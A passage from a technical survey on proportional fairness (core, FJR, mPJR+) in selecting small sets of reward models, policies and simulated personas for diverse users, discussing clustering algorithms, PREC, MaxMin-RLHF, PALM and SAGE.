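The choice between the core and mPJR+ matters more. A set of variants that satisfies mPJR+ is always in the (1+√2)-core, but a set with one variant at 0 and ten at 1 is in the exact core and violates mPJR+ however much the developer relaxes the distances. The Spatial Expanding Approvals Rule satisfies both, but in the eight-user example it would give three of the four places to the users at 0, which is wasteful for a menu from which each user picks one variant. For a panel or an ensemble, mPJR+ is the better condition. A developer whose users regularly switch between two or three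 variants could use the q-core with q set to that number.

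## What changes when a variant is trained on the users it serves?

The earlier guarantees treat each variant as fixed, so a user is not affected by who else picks the same one. That assumption fails if the developer divides users into k clusters and trains one reward model on each cluster's pooled feedback. Moving one person into a cluster then changes the model that everyone in it receives.

Caragiannis and colleagues call this non-centroid clustering. The developer chooses a partition of the users into at most k clusters, and user i's loss in a cluster C depends on the other members. They study two versions:

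- **Average loss** is the mean of d(i, j) over all members j of C, including i, whose distance is zero.
- **Maximum loss** is the largest d(i, j) over all members j of C.

Let ℓᵢ(C) be either loss for user i in cluster C, and let C(i) be user i's current cluster. A partition is in the α-core if there is no group S of at least n/k users such that α · ℓᵢ(S) < ℓᵢ(C(i)) for every i in S. In other words, no group that large could cut every member's loss by more than a factor of α by forming its own cluster.

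A cluster can score badly on this measure even if its centre is perfectly placed. Suppose Ana is at 0 on a line, Ben at 2, Cleo at −6 and Dan at 6, and each cluster's centre is the mean of its members' positions.

| Ana's cluster | Centre | Ana's distance to centre | Average loss | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Cleo, Dan | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Ana, Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Ana prefers to be grouped with Cleo and Dan if she cares only about the centre, and with Ben if she cares about the members. Choosing Cleo and Dan would be right if training reliably produced the mean, but her good fit there depends on their opposite tastes cancelling out. If Dan left, the group's centre would move from 0 to −3, whereas if Ben left the other group, its centre would move only from 1 to 0. Distance to fellow members therefore seems to measure how badly a pooled model could turn out for a user, which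 may be much worse than how it does turn out.

### How fair can a partition be?

If losses can take any values, no finite α is always achievable. Caragiannis and colleagues show this with k = 2 and four users, Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan. Ana, Ben and Cleo each want to share a cluster with exactly one of the other two. Ana prefers Ben, Ben prefers Cleo, and Cleo prefers Ana. Each has a loss of 0 with their preferred partner, 1 with the other, and infinity in any larger cluster or any cluster with Dan. If the developer pairs Ana with Ben, Cleo has to share with Dan. Ben and Cleo then object, because pairing up would reduce Ben's loss from 1 to 0 and Cleo's from infinity to 1. Every other partition faces a similar objection.

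With maximum loss and the triangle inequality, an adapted Greedy Capture guarantees a factor of 2. It grows balls around users instead of candidates. When a ball contains a quota of unassigned users, they become a cluster and the ball stops growing, because adding more distant users would harm those already in the cluster. For the same reason, users don't switch clusters at the end. If too few users remain to fill a quota, they form the last cluster.

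To see why this works, suppose a group S objects. Let i be the first member of S that the algorithm put in a cluster, and let R be the radius of the ball that formed that cluster.

1. Everyone in i's cluster is within R of the ball's centre, so i's loss is at most 2R.
2. All of S was still unassigned at that point. If every member had been less than R from i, the ball around i would have filled earlier. So some member is at least R from i, and i's loss in S would be at least R.
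3. User i therefore gains by a factor of at most 2.

The second step fails for average loss. S could contain one user at distance R from i and everyone else at i's position, so i's average loss in S could be as low as R divided by the size of the group. If q is n/k rounded up, the guarantee is only a (2q − 3)-core. For 1,000 users and k = 7, that is a factor of 283, which is no real protection. Caragiannis and colleagues leave open whether some constant factor is always achievable. If an objection needs at least δ quotas of users, with δ > 1, the factor falls to 2δ/(δ − 1), or 4 when δ = 2.

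No guarantee for average loss can be below (1+√3)/2, or about 1.366. The exact core can be empty even when all users lie on a line. For example, suppose there are 100 users and k = 2, with 49 users at 2, 49 at 3, one at 0 and one extremely far away. Nobody wants to share a cluster with the distant user.

1. If the users at 2 form a cluster with the user at 0, their average loss is 0.04. Replacing that user with someone from 3 would lower it to 0.02, and anyone at 3 would gladly leave the distant user.
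2. After that swap, the 49 users at 3 can all gain by forming a cluster with the user at 0.
3. After that, the users at 2 have to share with the distant user. They can win back the user at 0, whose average loss would fall from 2.94 to 1.96, and the cycle starts again.

With maximum loss, a core partition always exists on a line, and the developer can find it by repeatedly grouping the quota of remaining users who are closest together. Whether one exists for all distances was an open question until Bredereck, Deltl and colleagues (2025), in *The Core in Max-Loss Non-Centroid Clustering Can Be Empty*, showed that the core can be empty for every k of at least 3. Their smallest example has nine users and k = 3. There are four single users (a, b, c and d), two pairs (P and Q) whose members share a position, and one user extremely far from everybody. Five groups of three matter:

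| Group | Maximum loss of its members | Who would prefer the next group in the table |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, d | 1 for a, 2 for b and d | b |
| b and pair Q | 1.74 | pair Q |
| pair Q and c | 1.52 | c |
| c and pair P | 1.32 | pair P |
| pair P and a | 1.15 | a, who prefers the first group |

Each preference in the last column corresponds to a difference in loss of a factor of 2^(1/5), or about 1.149. The developer can form at most two of these groups at once, because neighbouring groups overlap. If it groups b with Q and P with a, c and d have to share a variant with the distant user, so Q and c object. Bredereck and colleagues check all the other partitions and find that the α-core is empty for every α below 1.149. A similar arrangement of points in a plane gives a lower bound of 1.138. The best factor for maximum loss is therefore between 1.149 and 2.

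### Fully justified representation

Caragiannis and colleagues also adapt a weaker condition from voting theory, fully justified representation (FJR). A partition satisfies α-FJR if there is no group S of at least n/k users such that

α · max ℓᵢ(S) < min ℓⱼ(C(j)), with both i and j ranging over S.

Under exact FJR, a group has an objection only if every member's loss in the new cluster would be lower than the lowest loss any member has now.

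Some partition always satisfies FJR, even for arbitrary losses. To find one, the developer repeatedly takes the remaining users and forms the group of at least quota size with the smallest maximum loss, then puts any leftover users in a final cluster. Suppose a group S then wants to leave. When the first member of S was assigned to a cluster, all of S was still available. The developer chose another group, whose largest loss was therefore no higher than S's would have been. That member's current loss is thus no higher than the largest loss in S, so S has no objection under FJR.

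The core fails because each person compares a new cluster only with their own current one, so preferences can form a cycle. FJR compares losses across people, so the group with the smallest loss has no better group to join. In the example with Ana, Ben and Cleo, pairing Ana with Ben satisfies FJR because Cleo's loss with Ben would be 1, which is no lower than Ben's current loss.

This use of a common scale is also the main objection to FJR. A developer needs some reason to think that a loss of 1 means the same for Ben as for Cleo. The core does not require this comparison. Under FJR, a group's strong complaint can also fail because one member is already doing fairly well. Suppose Ana's loss is 1 and nine other users each have a loss of 100. A new cluster would reduce Ana's loss to 0.5 and the others' to 2. Everyone's loss would fall by at least half, but the group has no objection under FJR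 because the others' new loss of 2 is more than Ana's current loss of 1.

Finding the tightest group is NP-hard for both average and maximum loss. The adapted Greedy Capture is fast, and the same partition satisfies 4-FJR for average loss and 2-FJR for maximum loss. In the experiments mentioned earlier, its FJR factor stayed very close to 1, and its values on the usual objectives, where lower is better, were less than twice those of the standard methods.

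FJR is also easier to check than the core, which has no known efficient audit in this setting. The auditor finds a tight group, records the strength of its objection, removes the member with the smallest current loss and repeats. With a fast approximate search for tight groups, this procedure estimates the FJR factor to within a factor of 4 for average loss and 2 for maximum loss.

### Caring about both the centre and the members

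A user may care about both the model and whose feedback shaped it. In their paper on unifying centroid and non-centroid clustering, Cookson and colleagues define a user's loss as the distance to the cluster's centre plus the largest distance to another member. The two distances can come from different spaces. For example, the first could measure how well a reward model suits the user, and the second how much the users' cultural backgrounds differ.

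The two versions of Greedy Capture conflict here. Adding a user to a cluster harms nobody when loss depends only on the centre, but when loss depends on the cluster's members, it can raise a loss from zero to a large value.

No other algorithm can guarantee finite core factors for centres and members separately. A counterexample has k = 3 and two groups of three users, with the groups extremely far apart. In each group, two users are 1 apart and the third is 10 from both. To avoid a member-based objection with a factor of 10 or more, each close pair must form its own cluster. The two remaining users then share the third cluster, and at least one of them is extremely far from its centre. That user can object together with a member of the nearby pair who is not at the pair's centre. A new centre at that member's position would cut the member's distance to 0 and the far user's to 10. Replacing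 10 with larger numbers rules out every finite combination of factors.

This impossibility depends on users having to use their own cluster's model. If the stranded user could use the nearby pair's model, their distance to it would already be 10, and the new centre would be no closer. A developer can usually allow this, because people can use a finished model even if their feedback didn't go into it. The conflict is more serious when access to a model depends on sharing data with the group.

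For the combined loss, Cookson and colleagues show that a choice in the 3-core always exists. Their algorithm has two phases.

1. It repeatedly picks the cluster and centre with the smallest maximum combined loss among the remaining users. Call that maximum r for each cluster.
2. It then lets users switch, but only into clusters where they would not push any original member's loss above 1.5r. A user switches only if the new cluster has a lower guaranteed limit on their loss than the old one.

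Every user therefore ends up with a loss of at most 1.5 times the r of their original cluster. Suppose a group S could gain by more than a factor of 3 with a new centre y. Let i be the member of S who joined a cluster first, and let r be the value for that cluster. Let j be the member who would have the largest loss in the new cluster around y. j's loss there is at least r, because otherwise the first phase would have picked S instead.

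- If j started in i's cluster, j's current loss is at most 1.5r, so j gains by a factor of at most 1.5.
- If the rules barred j from switching into i's cluster, the triangle inequality implies that i and j are more than 0.5r apart. User i's loss in S would then be more than 0.5r, compared with at most 1.5r now, so i gains by less than a factor of 3.
- If j could have switched, the limit on j's loss in i's cluster is at most j's loss in S, plus 1.5r, plus i's distance to y. That distance is below 0.5r, because i gains by more than a factor of 3. So j's current loss exceeds j's loss in S by less than 2r. Since the loss in S is at least r, j gains by less than a factor of 3.

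Carrying out the first phase exactly is NP-hard. A fast method finds a cluster whose largest loss is at most four times the minimum, but using it weakens the guarantee to 3 + 2√3, or about 6.46. Cookson and colleagues give a lower bound of 2, taken from Chen and colleagues' result for ordinary centroid clustering, which is the special case where all distances between members are zero. The newer centroid bound of 2.1508 also applies for the same reason.

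If both parts use the same distance, with weight λ on members and 1 − λ on the centre, a simpler polynomial-time method guarantees a factor of 2/λ. It runs the non-centroid Greedy Capture, then gives each cluster the candidate nearest to the user whose ball formed it. The factor is 2 when only members matter and 4 when the weights are equal. The same method satisfies 2-FJR for members and 5-FJR for centres at once, so the two aims no longer conflict when they share a distance and the core is weakened to FJR.

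### The benefit of more data

When the candidate variants are fixed, adding a user to a cluster can never lower its maximum loss, but it can when the variant is trained on the cluster's users, because the new user's data can improve the model for everyone.

Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, calculate both effects for federated learning, in which participants combine models without sharing their raw data. Suppose M participants each estimate an average from n samples. Let μ be the typical variance of a sample and σ² the variance of the true averages across participants. Working alone gives an expected squared error of μ/n. Pooling equally gives

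(1/M) · μ/n + (1 − 1/M) · σ².

Pooling therefore replaces part of the noise with an error from differences between people. It helps when n is below μ/σ² and hurts when n is above it. With μ = 10 and σ² = 1, the threshold is 10 samples:

| Samples each | Error alone | Error in a pair | Error with all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

A loss based only on distance cannot distinguish these rows. The formula assumes that participants do not know who resembles them, but clustering can lower σ² within each group. If σ² fell to 0.1, the threshold would rise to 100 samples, so pooling would also help people who had given much more feedback.

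The amount of data each person contributes also matters. If two participants have 5 samples each and a third has 25, the two with 5 samples each get an error of 1.5 when they pool their data. If one of them pools with the third participant instead, that person's error is 1.72, because the combined model mostly follows the larger data set. A few people who label responses constantly could dominate a reward model in the same way.

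Donahue and Kleinberg also let each participant choose how much weight to give everyone else's model. With optimal weights, everyone does best when all participants join, so there is no reason to form clusters. But this gives each person a different model, which a developer limited to k variants cannot do.

The same trade-off appears in preference learning. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, estimate each user's reward weights from pairwise comparisons and pool two users' data when their weights are confidently within a threshold γ of each other. Apart from logarithmic factors, their limit on a user's lost reward is proportional to

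√d · (1 + γ√N₁) / √λ₂.

Here d is the number of reward features, N₁ is the number of pooled comparisons from users whose preferences actually differ, and λ₂ measures how much the pooled data reveal about the least-covered direction of preference. Raising γ adds more data, which increases λ₂, but also adds more users with different preferences.

In experiments on synthetic data and Reddit summaries, Liu and colleagues report improvements of 61% over k-means and 80% over another clustering method, with pooling especially useful when samples were scarce. This agrees with the gains Kim and colleagues found for robot policies when feedback was sparse and noisy. But Liu and colleagues' method pools each user's data with data from that user's own set of neighbours and gives each user a separate policy, so the results support pooling similar users' data more than any particular division into k clusters.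 Targeted questions can reduce the need for pooling. When the existing data cover some directions poorly, one well-chosen comparison can be worth up to d ordinary ones.

A developer could replace distance with a direct estimate of how well a pooled model would predict each member's choices. The 2-core guarantee for maximum loss would no longer apply, but a partition satisfying FJR would still exist, because that result holds for arbitrary losses. Finding one could require training a model for every possible group, so the developer would probably use distances to propose a few partitions, train models for each, and compare the partitions on choices held back from training.

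## How are small sets of reward models and policies chosen now?

Some published methods for choosing a few reward models or policies fit users' labels as closely as possible, some raise the lowest reward, and some cover as many reward weights or tasks as they can. None is designed to find a set in the core, and any of these objectives can produce a set that a quota of users would block.

### Fitting users' labels

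In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) learned several reward models from mixed preference data by expectation-maximisation (EM). EM is a standard statistical method that here alternates between estimating which model best fits each person's choices and refitting each model to the choices of the people matched to it.

Later work uses the idea in different ways. Shashidhar and colleagues group annotators into clusters and train one reward model for each, with the very small gains reported earlier. *PrefMoE* (2026) puts several expert networks inside one reward model, with a router that selects among them. It did about as well as a single-encoder model when there were 10 annotators and clearly better when there were 100. This suggests that separate components help more as annotators become more varied, but the developer still gets one reward model, not a set to choose from.

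Preference-based reward clustering (PREC), the method behind Kim, Lee and colleagues' robot results, produces a short list. Users mark short clips of robot movement as good or bad, and the developer sets the number of clusters, K. (The ICML conference lists the paper under another title, *Toward Deployable Pluralistic Alignment in Robotics*.)

1. An encoder network learns to predict how each action changes the robot's state, using everybody's clips. It ignores the labels at this stage, so labelling mistakes can't affect it.
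2. PREC adds K small reward models on top of the encoder. Each one predicts the probability that a user would call a clip good.
3. For each user and each reward model, PREC multiplies together the probabilities that the model gives to the user's actual labels. It assigns the user to the model with the highest product, after adjusting for a fixed prior on cluster sizes.
4. It retrains each reward model on the labels of its own users, and gives everybody else's labels 5% of the normal weight. This "leak" keeps a model with very few users from overfitting.
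5. After eight rounds of steps 3 and 4, PREC trains one policy for each reward model.

Kim, Lee and colleagues prove that steps 3 and 4 never decrease a bound on the log-likelihood of the labels, provided each retraining improves the weighted fit. The bound therefore converges, but the clusters may not be the best possible.

The experiments used 30 simulated users in each of four locomotion environments. Each user weighted three traits, such as stability and energy efficiency, and called a clip good if its weighted score was above 0.5. The table shows how well PREC recovered groups of similar users from 50 labels per user. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when users are close to their own cluster and far from the nearest other cluster.

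| Number of clusters | PREC | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

Unlike PREC, the best alternatives were given the three traits that mattered. They estimated each user's tastes separately, then ran k-means on the estimates. PREC's growing lead probably comes from the noise in those estimates, since finer clusters require finer distinctions between users.

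PREC's advantage depends on labels being scarce. Kim, Lee and colleagues report that in the Hopper environment, PREC far outperformed both separate policies and a single pooled policy when each user gave 10 to 50 labels, but separate policies had the highest mean utility when each user gave 500. They also report that the pooled policy was at or near the top for the worst-off 30% of users when labels were few, so PREC's large lead can only apply to the other measures.

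The results for the Ant environment also contain an error. A stripped-down version of PREC has a mean utility of 0.413 and a geometric mean of 0.421, but a geometric mean can't be higher than the ordinary mean. This doesn't undermine the main comparison, but it is a reason to replicate the results. A test with real people would be even more valuable, and Kim, Lee and colleagues list that as future work.

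None of the reported measures shows whether PREC's policies are in the core. The average for the worst-off 30% shows how badly those users are served, but not whether enough of them would prefer the same alternative. With 30 users and five policies, an objection needs at least six users under either quota. The researchers know every simulated user's preferences and trained a separate policy for each user, so they could easily have counted how many users score each of those 30 policies above all five of PREC's.

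### Why the best fit can be blocked

Methods like PREC try to maximise the total log-likelihood, which adds up how well each user's labels fit the model for that user's cluster. If each user were a point and the models assumed normally distributed errors of equal variance, maximising this total with hard assignments would be equivalent to k-means. These methods therefore share a problem with k-means, which can merge two tight groups to split a looser one.

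Suppose 12 users label the same 50 clips and k = 3. The four users in group A agree on every clip, and so do the four in group B, but A and B disagree about two clips. The other four users form two pairs, C and D, which disagree with each other about 20 clips and with each of A and B about at least 20.

With three reward models, two of the four groups have to share a model. On a disputed clip, a shared model does best by giving "good" a probability of 50%, which lowers the log-likelihood by ln 2 (about 0.69) for each user who labelled the clip. Let a user's loss be the expected number of clips on which the model gets that user's label wrong.

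| Groups that share a model | Log-likelihood lost | Loss for each user who shares |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 × 8 × 0.69 ≈ 11 | 1 |
| C and D | 20 × 4 × 0.69 ≈ 55 | 10 |

The best fit puts A and B together. The four users in A make up a quota, and a model trained only on their labels would reduce their loss from 1 to 0, so they can block this choice for every α.

If C and D share a model instead, the choice is in the core. Nobody in A or B has any loss, and no model could be better for both C and D, because any gain for one pair on a disputed clip is an equal loss for the other. As in the earlier example with 12 users on a line, the core choice has a much higher total loss, because four users lose 10 each so that eight can avoid losing 1 each.

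Likelihood also gives more weight to users who provide more labels. A user who labels 500 clips has ten times as much influence on the total as one who labels 50. This didn't matter in PREC's experiments because all users in an environment gave the same number of labels, but it would matter in a product where a few enthusiasts supply most of the feedback. Dividing each user's log-likelihood by their number of labels would solve this problem, though not the first.

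### Raising the lowest reward

Chakraborty and colleagues use their mixture of reward models to train one policy. They choose the policy π that maximises

min over groups u of E[r_u(π)],

where r_u is the reward model for group u. This max-min rule follows the egalitarian principle of helping whoever is worst off. Their experiments used GPT-2 and a language model with 7 billion parameters.

A majority can object to the max-min policy. Suppose 90% of users are at 0 on a line, 10% are at 1, and reward falls with distance. The max-min policy is then at 0.5, and under the Droop quota the 90% can block it in favour of a policy at 0. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off would still accept the policy at 0.5, as with the k-center objective.

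A more basic problem is that preference data does not show which group is worst off. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people's choices depend only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 5 to all of group A's rewards leaves every predicted choice unchanged. The table shows how this affects the max-min rule when there are two possible responses.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Max-min choice |
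|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's reward | 3 | 0 | |
| Group B's reward | 1 | 2 | |
| Lowest reward | 1 | 0 | Response 1 |
| Lowest reward after adding 5 for group A | 1 | 2 | Response 2 |

Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak assumptions, a weighted sum (plus a constant) is the only way to combine the groups' rewards that gives the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the data. This rules out max-min and Nash welfare, which is based on the product of utilities. They recommend the plain average. The exact core avoids the problem differently, because it depends only on how each user ranks the variants.

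Two papers build on the max-min approach. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) uses the same learned features for all groups but gives each group its own weights on them, which should help groups with little data. *MPO* (2025) shows how max-min training relates to training on a weighted sum of rewards, since the lowest reward is the weighted sum with the least favourable weights. Both papers still look for one good compromise, whereas a developer with k variants can avoid some compromises.

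### Covering every reward weight

PALM, the algorithm that Kim, Moondra and colleagues propose in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, starts from a fixed list of d reward functions. A policy π has the following score under the weights w:

J_w(π) = Σᵢ wᵢ · E[rᵢ] − f(π)

Here f(π) is a penalty for straying from the original model. A set P of policies is an (ε, δ)-approximate portfolio if, for every possible w, some policy π in P satisfies

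J_w(π) ≥ (1 − ε) · opt(w) − δ,

where opt(w) is the best score that any policy can reach under w. Whatever weights a user has, the portfolio therefore contains a policy that is nearly ideal for that user. PALM builds it in three stages.

PALM first builds a finite grid of weight vectors. In each vector, one weight is set to 1, and each of the others is either 0 or a number from a series that starts at a small value α and grows by a fixed percentage until it reaches 1. PALM then rescales each vector so that its weights sum to 1. A grid with even steps of 0.1 would represent the weights (0.95, 0.05) as (0.9, 0.1), which doubles the second weight. Percentage steps avoid such errors, and starting the series at α avoids infinitely many points near zero.

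**Lazy search.** Training a policy for every grid point would take far too much compute, so PALM looks for points that its existing policies cover. It can do this because opt(w) is a convex function of w. Suppose the best possible score is 0.8 when all the weight is on the first reward and 0.6 when it is all on the second. At equal weights, no policy can score more than 0.7, the average of the two. If a trained policy scores 0.68 there, it is at most 0.02 below the best, and PALM may not need to train another. If the possible shortfall is too large, PALM trains a policy for the grid point where it is largest and checks again.

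PALM then prunes the trained policies. It keeps the one that covers the most grid points, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most of the remaining points, until the kept policies cover the whole grid.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues prove that the portfolio has at most

d · (2 + (6/μ) · ln(1/α))^(d−1)

policies, where μ sets the percentage tolerance. The guarantee is then ε ≤ 2μ and δ ≤ 3dαR + 2μF, where R is the largest total of absolute expected rewards and F is the largest penalty. With three rewards, μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the bound allows about 232,000 policies. Even that guarantees only ε ≤ 0.2, plus an additive loss of up to 0.09R if there is no penalty. The formula is therefore no help in planning a menu.

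In practice, the portfolios were very small. On the HelpSteer data set, with four rewards, the grid had 14,911 points, but PALM trained only 11 or 12 policies and kept five. The next table compares PALM with portfolios of the same size built from evenly spaced or random weights. It shows the largest percentage of the achievable score that a user would lose at any tested weight vector.

| Task | Rewards | Policies | PALM | Even spacing | Random |
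|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths answers | 2 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| Safety | 2 | 3 | 1.6% | 3.2% | 61.6% |
| Safety | 2 | 4 | 0.04% | 1.0% | 53.2% |
| General assistant | 3 | 3 | 3.5% | 5.0% | 34.9% |
| General assistant | 3 | 6 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 26.3% |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 3 | 14.2% | 38.4% | 50.5% |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% | 41.3% |

PALM has an advantage in this comparison because it trains more policies than it keeps, while the other two methods keep every policy they train. Kim, Moondra and colleagues also tried an evenly spaced grid with the same search and pruning, training about as many policies. Its largest loss with five policies on HelpSteer was 9.8%, so the search accounts for part of the improvement and the special grid for the rest. When they replaced the pruning step with k-means, the loss rose to 16.1%.

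PALM doesn't do best on every measure, since random weights gave a smaller absolute loss with three policies on HelpSteer (0.14 against 0.17). The "largest loss" is also only the largest among 20 to 200 sampled weight vectors. Still, the results are good evidence that a handful of policies can cover a few reward functions well. With three policies, PALM's loss rose only from 14.2% to 16.7% when HelpSteer was extended from four rewards to all 19, which is encouraging because the size bound grows exponentially with the number of rewards.

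Evenly spaced weights can waste places in a small set on variants that give nearly the same answers. For one prompt, which asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the model gave nearly the same answer with weights of (0.5, 0.5) as with (0, 1). Its answer was clearly different with the weights PALM chose, about (0.70, 0.30).

### PALM and the core

PALM protects every weight vector, however few users hold it. If a user can lose at most 2% of the achievable score, a group with 0.1% of the users has the same protection as one with 30%. No group of any size has an objection when the developer ignores gains below the portfolio's tolerance. PALM achieves this by letting the portfolio grow until it meets the tolerance. The core takes the portfolio size k as given and bases a group's protection on its number of users, so it gives small groups no such guarantee.

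If k is fixed, choosing variants to cover every weight can leave large groups of users with an objection. Suppose there are two rewards, and distance is the difference in the weight on the first. Placing three variants at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 minimizes the largest distance from any weight to its nearest variant. But if 40% of users are at 0.4, 20% at 0.5 and 40% at 0.6, everyone uses the middle variant. Either group of 40% can then object, since a variant at its own position would reduce its loss to zero. Variants at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 would reduce every user's loss to zero.

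A developer could replace PALM's grid with the estimated weights of real users, so that the search trains policies only for trade-offs that somebody wants. The pruning step would still not account for group sizes unless the developer changed it too.

*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, builds portfolios of policies that cover different ways of combining rewards. It uses a family of welfare measures called p-means, which range from the ordinary average to the lowest value. Such a portfolio helps someone who has to pick one policy for everybody and is unsure how much priority to give the worst-off. The core does not apply directly, because users don't each pick their own policy from the set.

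### Covering as many tasks as possible

Ge, Lanier and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Policy Committees for Effective Personalization in MDPs with Diverse Tasks*, fix the number of policies and the tolerance ε, and leave some tasks uncovered. A committee of policies is an (ε, 1−δ)-cover if, for at least a share 1 − δ of the tasks, some policy in it scores within ε of the best possible. They try to make δ as small as possible. Their tasks are for a robot, but a user's preferences can play the same role.

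In one of their examples, a robot has five tasks, which are to run at speeds of 10, 12, 20, 22 and 100, and a policy succeeds if it comes within 1 of the target. With two policies, k-means would choose speeds of 16 and 100 and succeed at only one task. A committee with speeds of 11 and 21 succeeds at four. If the five tasks were users, the k-means choice would also not be in the core under the Droop quota, which is two users here, because the users at 10 and 12 would both be better off with 11. The committee's choice is in the core under the Hare quota, which is three users. Under the Droop quota, the users at 22 and 100 can still object because both would be closer to 22, although the user at 100 would only go from 79 to 78 away.

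Like PALM, this approach treats each task as a point in a space of parameters. It clusters the points first and then trains one policy per cluster, so k policies take only k training runs. Ge and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for the clustering step can guarantee coverage anywhere near the best when the number of dimensions is large, even with one policy. They also give an algorithm with a guarantee for low dimensions.

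They also describe a greedy method, which repeatedly picks the point that lies within ε of the most uncovered tasks. They offer it only as a heuristic, but it is fair in one sense when the points are users. If a quota of users are all within ε of the same candidate, the method covers at least one of them.

1. At every step, the method could have picked y and covered at least n/k new users.
2. It always picks the candidate that covers the most new users, so each of its k choices covered at least n/k.
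3. Together they covered all n users, which contradicts the assumption.

So at least one member of any such group has a variant within ε. This is PRF's condition for groups of one quota, but it is met here only at the distance ε. Greedy Capture satisfies it at every distance at once, and its guarantee for the core depends on that.

With only one distance threshold, the result can be very unfair. Let ε = 1 and k = 2, with three users at 0, two at 5 and one each at 100, 103, 106, 109 and 112. The candidates are the users' positions. Variants at 0 and 5 cover five users, the most possible, because no candidate covers more than one of the distant users. But the five distant users make up a quota, and a variant at 106 would reduce each one's distance by a factor of more than 15. Counting successes makes sense for a robot that either reaches its target speed or fails. For users, it treats a variant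 slightly outside the threshold the same as a useless one.

### Has anyone tested the core on language models?

There seems to be no published test of the core on a fixed set of language-model variants, although one could easily be missed in a paper on another subject. The closest work is *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026), which uses users' votes in head-to-head comparisons to choose k models. Its goal is local stability, which roughly means that no group of about 1/k of the users prefers the same unchosen model to all k chosen ones. Local stability is the exact core with rankings in place of distances, and the paper's algorithms satisfy it approximately.

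To get this guarantee, the algorithms have to choose which two models each user sees next, based on that user's earlier votes and everyone else's. A developer running its own survey could do this, but most existing preference data sets were collected without this control. The paper also assumes that a user's type completely determines their ranking, so it doesn't account for users who would answer differently on another day.

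### A procedure for adding the core

The following procedure, built from the theoretical results above, is one way a developer could choose k variants with the core in mind. Nobody appears to have tried it as a whole.

1. **Estimate users' positions.** Draw a random sample of users and set part of it aside for the final audit. Estimate each remaining user's position from some of their answers, and check that it predicts their other answers better than a randomly chosen user's position does. If it doesn't, the data gives no reason to offer more than one variant.
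2. **List the candidates.** If the developer already has trained policies, use those that pass its safety tests. If not, treat the users' positions as the candidates and postpone the training.
3. **Run Greedy Capture.** Use the Droop quota, and fill any empty places with the candidates that reduce total loss most. If the list is short, test every set instead.
4. **Train any missing variants.** Use the pooled labels of users near each chosen position.
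5. **Audit the finished variants on the users set aside.** Use blind comparisons between each user's favourite on the menu and a candidate left off it. If a quota prefers the same candidate by a noticeable margin, swap it in as Local Capture would, or add it to the menu.

The selection step would require no extra training for a developer who already uses PALM. PALM trained up to 12 policies on HelpSteer to keep five, and there are only 792 ways to choose five from 12. The developer could calculate every sampled user's regret for each policy, then search all 792 sets for the one with the smallest α. That α might be large because regret can violate the triangle inequality, but the developer would know its value.

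PREC could also supply candidates. Running it with two, three and five clusters produces ten policies, and the developer could choose from all ten instead of only the five from the last run. PREC assigns users to policies by how well a reward model fits their labels, but a user may like another cluster's policy better. Choosing from all ten would also correct for this.

Training weakens the guarantee from step 3, which applies to the chosen positions. A policy trained on pooled labels may end up at a different position, and two policies trained for different positions may behave almost identically, as in the rabbit example. So the audit has to use the finished variants and working versions of the candidates that were left out. If the omitted candidates exist only as positions, the developer could save money by training just the one or two that look most popular.

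The first step is the most likely to fail. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the reward learned for a user predicted that user's choices no better than rewards learned for other people, so the procedure would stop at this step with a single variant. It is more likely to work where tastes differ strongly and users give clear feedback, or where the developer can ask people to compare finished variants directly.

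## How are personas and simulated individuals chosen?

Users pick from a menu of personas that stays the same for every prompt. In *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*, Milli, Berker and colleagues (2026) propose simulation-augmented generation (SAGE), a system that consults different personas for each prompt. They intend it for questions about what people ought to do or think, such as whether a country should have mandatory military service. They worry that a model answering such questions alone may steer users toward particular conclusions instead of helping them reach their own.

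Each persona in SAGE is a language model that simulates one individual, using information about that person to answer as they would. The system handles a prompt in four steps.

1. It chooses a population that suits the prompt, such as the people of the user's country. The user may be able to change this choice.
2. A router selects k simulated people from that population.
3. Each of them answers the prompt.
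4. The system combines the k answers into one response and discloses whom it consulted and how representative the response is.

Kraiczy and colleagues use proportional clustering for the second step. Querying every simulated person would be slow and expensive, and the answers would take up too much of the model's context window.

### A new slate for every prompt

The k answers form a slate, and all of them go into the response, so users don't choose among them. mPJR+ therefore suits a slate better than the core does, as it does for a panel or an ensemble. It entitles a group the size of ℓ quotas to ℓ nearby answers.

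A panel that represents a population on one prompt may not represent it on another, because someone may agree with most people about military service but hold a rare view about parenting. Kraiczy and colleagues contrast their approach with modular pluralism, an earlier system that uses a fixed set of models for different communities.

The choice of population may matter as much as the choice of k. With k = 10, a group with 15% of a country's people has a claim to an answer. The same group could be less than 1% of the world's people, so it would have no claim if the system consulted the whole world. mPJR+ takes the population as given, so it can't be used to decide which population is right.

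### From rewards to distances

Kraiczy and colleagues first state their condition, reward PJR+, in terms of rewards. It applies to any group of at least ℓ · n/k people and any answer left off the slate. If every member of the group would give that answer a reward of at least t, then at least ℓ answers on the slate must each get a reward of at least t from some member.

To connect this to clustering, they assume factorised rewards like those described earlier, except that a person's weights, now called the preference vector, can change with the prompt. Preference vectors and response embeddings all have length 1, so the reward is the cosine of the angle between them. For each person, there is a possible response whose embedding points in exactly the same direction as the preference vector, which gives the maximum reward of 1.

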